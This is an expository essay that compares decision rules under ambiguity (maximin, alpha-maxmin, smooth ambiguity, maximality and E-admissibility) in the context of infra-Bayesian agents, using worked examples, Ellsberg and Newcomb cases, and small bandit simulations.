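*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues) gives an example with three options. State 1 has probability p, which lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and state 2 occurs otherwise. Option f pays 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, g does the reverse, and h pays 0.4 in both. The lower expectation is 0.25 for f and g and 0.4 for h, so the maximin rule chooses h. But f has a higher expectation than h whenever p is above 0.4, and g does whenever p is below 0.6, so h is not the best option for any value of p.

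An agent that can toss a fair coin to choose between f and g avoids this problem, because the toss has an expected payoff of 0.5 whatever p is. Troffaes (2007) gives a similar example with six bets in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*. The maximin rule picks a sure 2.35, although a random choice between two other bets yields 2.40 on average in either state. But randomising doesn't help if only f and h are on offer and p lies between 0.39 and 0.99. The maximin rule still chooses h, giving up a possible advantage of 0.59 to avoid a possible shortfall of 0.01.

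### Less extreme ways to rank options

*Alpha-maxmin* gives some weight to the best case too:

V(f) = a · (lowest expected utility of f) + (1 − a) · (highest expected utility of f)

The number a, between 0 and 1, measures pessimism, and a = 1 gives the maximin rule. Gilboa and Marinacci credit the idea to Jaffray, who in 1988 combined Hurwicz's rule with sets of priors. In the three-option example, f and g are each worth 0.75 − 0.5a, so they beat h if a is below 0.7. If only f and h are available, f beats h for every a below 0.98.

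Economists have trouble measuring a because, as in the earlier urn example, a moderate pessimist with a wide set can make the same choices as a complete pessimist with a narrow one. This matters less for an artificial agent, whose designer can specify the set and a separately.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, use every distribution in the set. Their *smooth ambiguity* rule ranks acts by

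V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])]

where μ gives each distribution π a weight and φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, this is Bayesian decision theory with the average distribution. If φ is concave, the decision maker dislikes acts whose expected utility varies a lot from one distribution to another.

Suppose μ gives equal weight to p = 0.25 and p = 0.75, and φ(x) = −exp(−αx)/α, where a larger α means more aversion to ambiguity. Then f and g are each as good as a sure payoff of 0.469 for α = 1, 0.319 for α = 10 and 0.257 for α = 100. They beat h if α is below about 3.6. As α grows, their value approaches the worst case, 0.25, so the maximin rule is the limit of infinite aversion. If the choice is between f and h alone, and μ instead gives equal weight to p = 0.39 and p = 0.99, h is better only if α exceeds 69.

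In an early draft of their paper, Klibanoff and colleagues objected that the set of priors in maxmin expected utility mixes a person's information with their attitude to ambiguity. Gajdos and colleagues later made a similar objection. If the set contains only information, as in infra-Bayesianism, everybody must have the same extreme attitude.

The smooth rule needs the weights μ, which are hard to justify in the cases infra-Bayesianism was designed for. The 2005 theory relies on preferences over bets about which distribution is correct. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the rule from preferences over Anscombe and Aumann's acts, and study the special case of a decision maker who believes that data can reveal the true distribution. In Kosoy's world of bits, where only the even-numbered bits follow a pattern, the odd-numbered bits may never settle into any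 distribution that data could reveal. A smooth agent would still have to assign weights to all the ways nature might produce them.

### Rules that leave several options open

Two further rules can leave options unranked. Walley's rule, *maximality*, rejects an option only if some other option has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Levi's rule, *E-admissibility*, is stricter and keeps only the options that are best under at least one distribution.

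| Rule | Choice from f, g and h |
|---|---|
| Maximin | h |
| Alpha-maxmin | f or g if a is below 0.7, otherwise h |
| Smooth ambiguity, with the weights above | f or g if α is below about 3.6, otherwise h |
| Maximality | Any of the three |
| E-admissibility | f or g |

E-admissibility thus rejects the option that the maximin rule selects. Maximality allows h because neither f nor g is better for every p. If the agent can randomise, the coin toss between f and g beats h for every p, and maximality rejects h too. Schervish and colleagues cite Walley's theorem that E-admissibility and maximality agree whenever the set of options is convex and the credal set is closed.

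Troffaes points out that under both rules, better information narrows the choice, whereas the maximin rule usually picks a single option even in complete ignorance. The drawback is that an agent may need another rule to choose among the remaining options. Levi applies further tests, such as how secure an option is. In the choice between f and h with p from 0.39 to 0.99, both rules allow h as well as f.

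Maximality and E-admissibility compare options under one distribution at a time, which makes sense only if the choice doesn't affect the distribution. Troffaes states this assumption. In Newcomb's problem with two fixed environments, taking both boxes always earns 1 more, so both rules reject taking only box B. Adding Nirvana, the imaginary reward for proving a prediction wrong, makes each choice best in one environment, so both rules then allow either choice.

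Alpha-maxmin also conflicts with Nirvana. Nirvana works because the maximin rule ignores good possibilities, but if a is below 1, an infinite reward in the best case makes both choices infinitely good. An alpha-maxmin agent can still solve the problem if its hypothesis directly assigns 100 to taking only B and 1 to taking both. The conflict is therefore an argument for the maximin rule only where a hypothesis relies on Nirvana.

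### Is aversion to ambiguity irrational?

Under all these rules, ambiguity can be a reason to choose differently from a Bayesian. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) reject this idea in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*. They argue that economists who treat the popular choices in Ellsberg's experiment as rational must also accept behaviour they would normally consider absurd, such as caring about sunk costs or avoiding information.

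Ellsberg's urn contains red, black and yellow balls, and only the probability of red, 1/3, is known. Suppose a bettor can pay 0.3 to receive 1 if the ball drawn is yellow. The bettor then learns whether it is yellow and, if not, bets on red or black. Under maxmin, the best plan is to pay and bet on black, which guarantees an expected payoff of 2/3 − 0.3, or about 0.37. Not paying and betting on red guarantees only about 0.33, but this becomes the best plan if the price rises to 0.4. A bettor who follows the best plan therefore bets on black after paying and on red after not paying, even though in both cases the bettor already knows the ball is not yellow and any payment has already been made.

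Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain’t bad*, replies that anyone who allows unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity must give up either consequentialism or *dynamic consistency*, which requires people to carry out their original plans. The sunk-cost bettor gives up consequentialism by letting a past payment affect the later bet. Siniscalchi sees nothing illogical in this, though he is uneasy about agents who receive the same information in two problems but then perceive ambiguity differently in each.

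People who give up dynamic consistency may avoid information, and Siniscalchi explains this as a need for commitment. Suppose one bet wins on red or yellow and another wins on black alone. Without further information, the first bet is better because it guarantees a 1/3 chance of winning. A bettor who first hears whether the ball is yellow could plan to take the first bet if it is and the second if it isn't. That plan wins on black or yellow, so it guarantees a 2/3 chance. But if the bettor hears "not yellow" and conditions every prior on it, the worst-case probability is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the bettor takes the first bet instead. The information therefore raises the guaranteed chance of winning only if the bettor can commit to the plan in advance.

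An infra-Bayesian agent keeps to its plan and gets the 2/3, but it also bets like the person with the sunk cost. This behaviour is defensible, because the bet on black hedges the payment on yellow. It is harder to answer Al-Najjar and Weinstein's second complaint, that the "beliefs" in these theories are not beliefs in the usual sense because the theories have no useful notion of updating. The weights an infra-Bayesian agent gives its hypotheses do depend on its plans as well as on the evidence.

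Their third argument is that people make Ellsberg's choices out of habit. In ordinary life someone can often manipulate the odds, so caution is sensible, and people carry it over to experiments where nobody can. This explanation is plausible, and it supports the infra-Bayesian case, since an agent in the open world does face others who can manipulate the odds. Nehring agrees with the critique of ambiguity aversion, but proposes that a rational agent should seek robust choices instead of returning to a single prior.

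### How pessimistic is an infra-Bayesian agent?

The infra-Bayesian agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis, then averages these values across hypotheses. Suppose it gives weight w to the hypothesis that p lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and weight 1 − w to the hypothesis that p is exactly 0.75. Option f is then worth 0.25w + 0.75(1 − w), so f beats h if the second hypothesis has a weight of just over 0.3. A hypothesis that lets nature set every reward to 0 adds 0 to the value of every policy, so it doesn't change their order.

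The agent can also learn to exploit the narrower hypothesis, as in a robust bandit. If the choice between f, g and h recurs and p is always 0.75, a learner with low maximin regret eventually earns about 0.75 a round, instead of the 0.4 from h. This answers much of the original objection, but only if the decision is repeated, the agent's hypotheses include the narrower one, and the agent can test it without risking disaster.

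Kosoy has proposed a different defence, based on which decision rules make learning possible. She considers rules that score a credal set by any continuous function of it. She calls a class of hypotheses learnable under a rule if a single learning policy does nearly as well as possible under each hypothesis, provided the agent cares enough about the distant future. One class that is learnable under the maximin rule consists of all finite decision processes with credal sets in which the agent can always get from any state to any other.

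Many alternatives fail this test. For instance, a rule that adds the worst-case profit to the worst-case safety record, with a separate worst distribution for each, is not learnable in general. Rules under which enlarging the set never lowers the score seem to be learnable, but they amount to assuming that nature cooperates. Alpha-maxmin is learnable too, so the argument does not single out the maximin rule. Whether any other learnable rules exist is an open problem. If there are none, the maximin rule and its mixtures with the best case would have a justification that does not come from axioms about preferences. The smooth rule is not part of this comparison because it needs weights as well as a set.

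The maximin rule is also more flexible than it looks, because it can reproduce some of its rivals with a different hypothesis. Appel proved a general result of this kind, following an idea of Kosoy's. Suppose a designer scores each policy by

min over environments e of V(e, expected reward in e)

where V rises with the expected reward, at a rate that stays above some positive number, and doesn't bend too sharply. Then some causal law makes the maximin rule rank all policies in the same order. For example, a designer might want a reward of 0.9 in an easy environment and 0.2 in a hard one, and score policies by how far they exceed or miss these targets. A policy that earns 0.95 and 0.25 then beats one that earns 0.5 and 0.3, although its plain worst case is lower.

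With finitely many states and rewards between 0 and 1, the smooth rule also meets the definition of an infradistribution if φ is concave, has a bounded slope and is rescaled so that φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1. Its value is then monotone, concave and Lipschitz in the rewards. Rules that favour ambiguity do not fit. For example, an alpha-maxmin agent with a = 0 values f and g at 0.75 each but an equal mixture of them at 0.5, which no concave functional allows. An infra-Bayesian agent can therefore be less cautious than the plain worst case, but the designer still has to decide how cautious it should be.

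### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues tested the rule in small simulations in May 2026. In one, an agent chooses between two arms. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities can change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average of 0.4. Its worst-case regret is 0.3 per round, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always picks the first arm.

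This is weak evidence against Bayesian agents. Each Bayesian rival was certain of one pair of probabilities at a corner of the allowed range. Aryal and colleagues chose these priors to show how much the prior matters, and they note that a uniform prior over the range also picks the second arm. Alpha-maxmin picks it too, for every value of alpha, because the second arm's range is 0.1 higher at both ends. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and it correctly takes one box when the accuracy is above 55% and both when it is below.

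The most informative experiment is a bandit with a possible trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If the world is risky rather than safe, the better-looking arm also has a small chance of giving −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is which, but puts the safe and risky worlds in one set without assigning them probabilities. The table compares it with *greedy* Bayesian agents, which always pick the arm with the highest expected immediate reward.

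| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% for risky | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution leads to a regret of about 39. These figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which the trap is triggered on 1% of pulls. If so, a regret of 39.6 means that the agent pulled the poorer arm 99 times out of 100 and never began to exploit the safe world. It had no safe way to learn which kind of world it was in, because only the suspicious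 arm behaves differently in the two.

With those odds, pulling the better-looking arm gains 0.4 in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so a greedy Bayesian avoids it whenever the probability of a risky world is above 4%. A 50% prior on a risky world would have made the Bayesian agent as cautious as the infra-Bayesian rule, so it fails here only when it is wrongly confident that the world is safe. The infra-Bayesian agent could treat the safe worlds as a separate hypothesis with its own prior weight, but it would try the better-looking arm only if that weight exceeded 96%, which is equivalent to the Bayesian's threshold.
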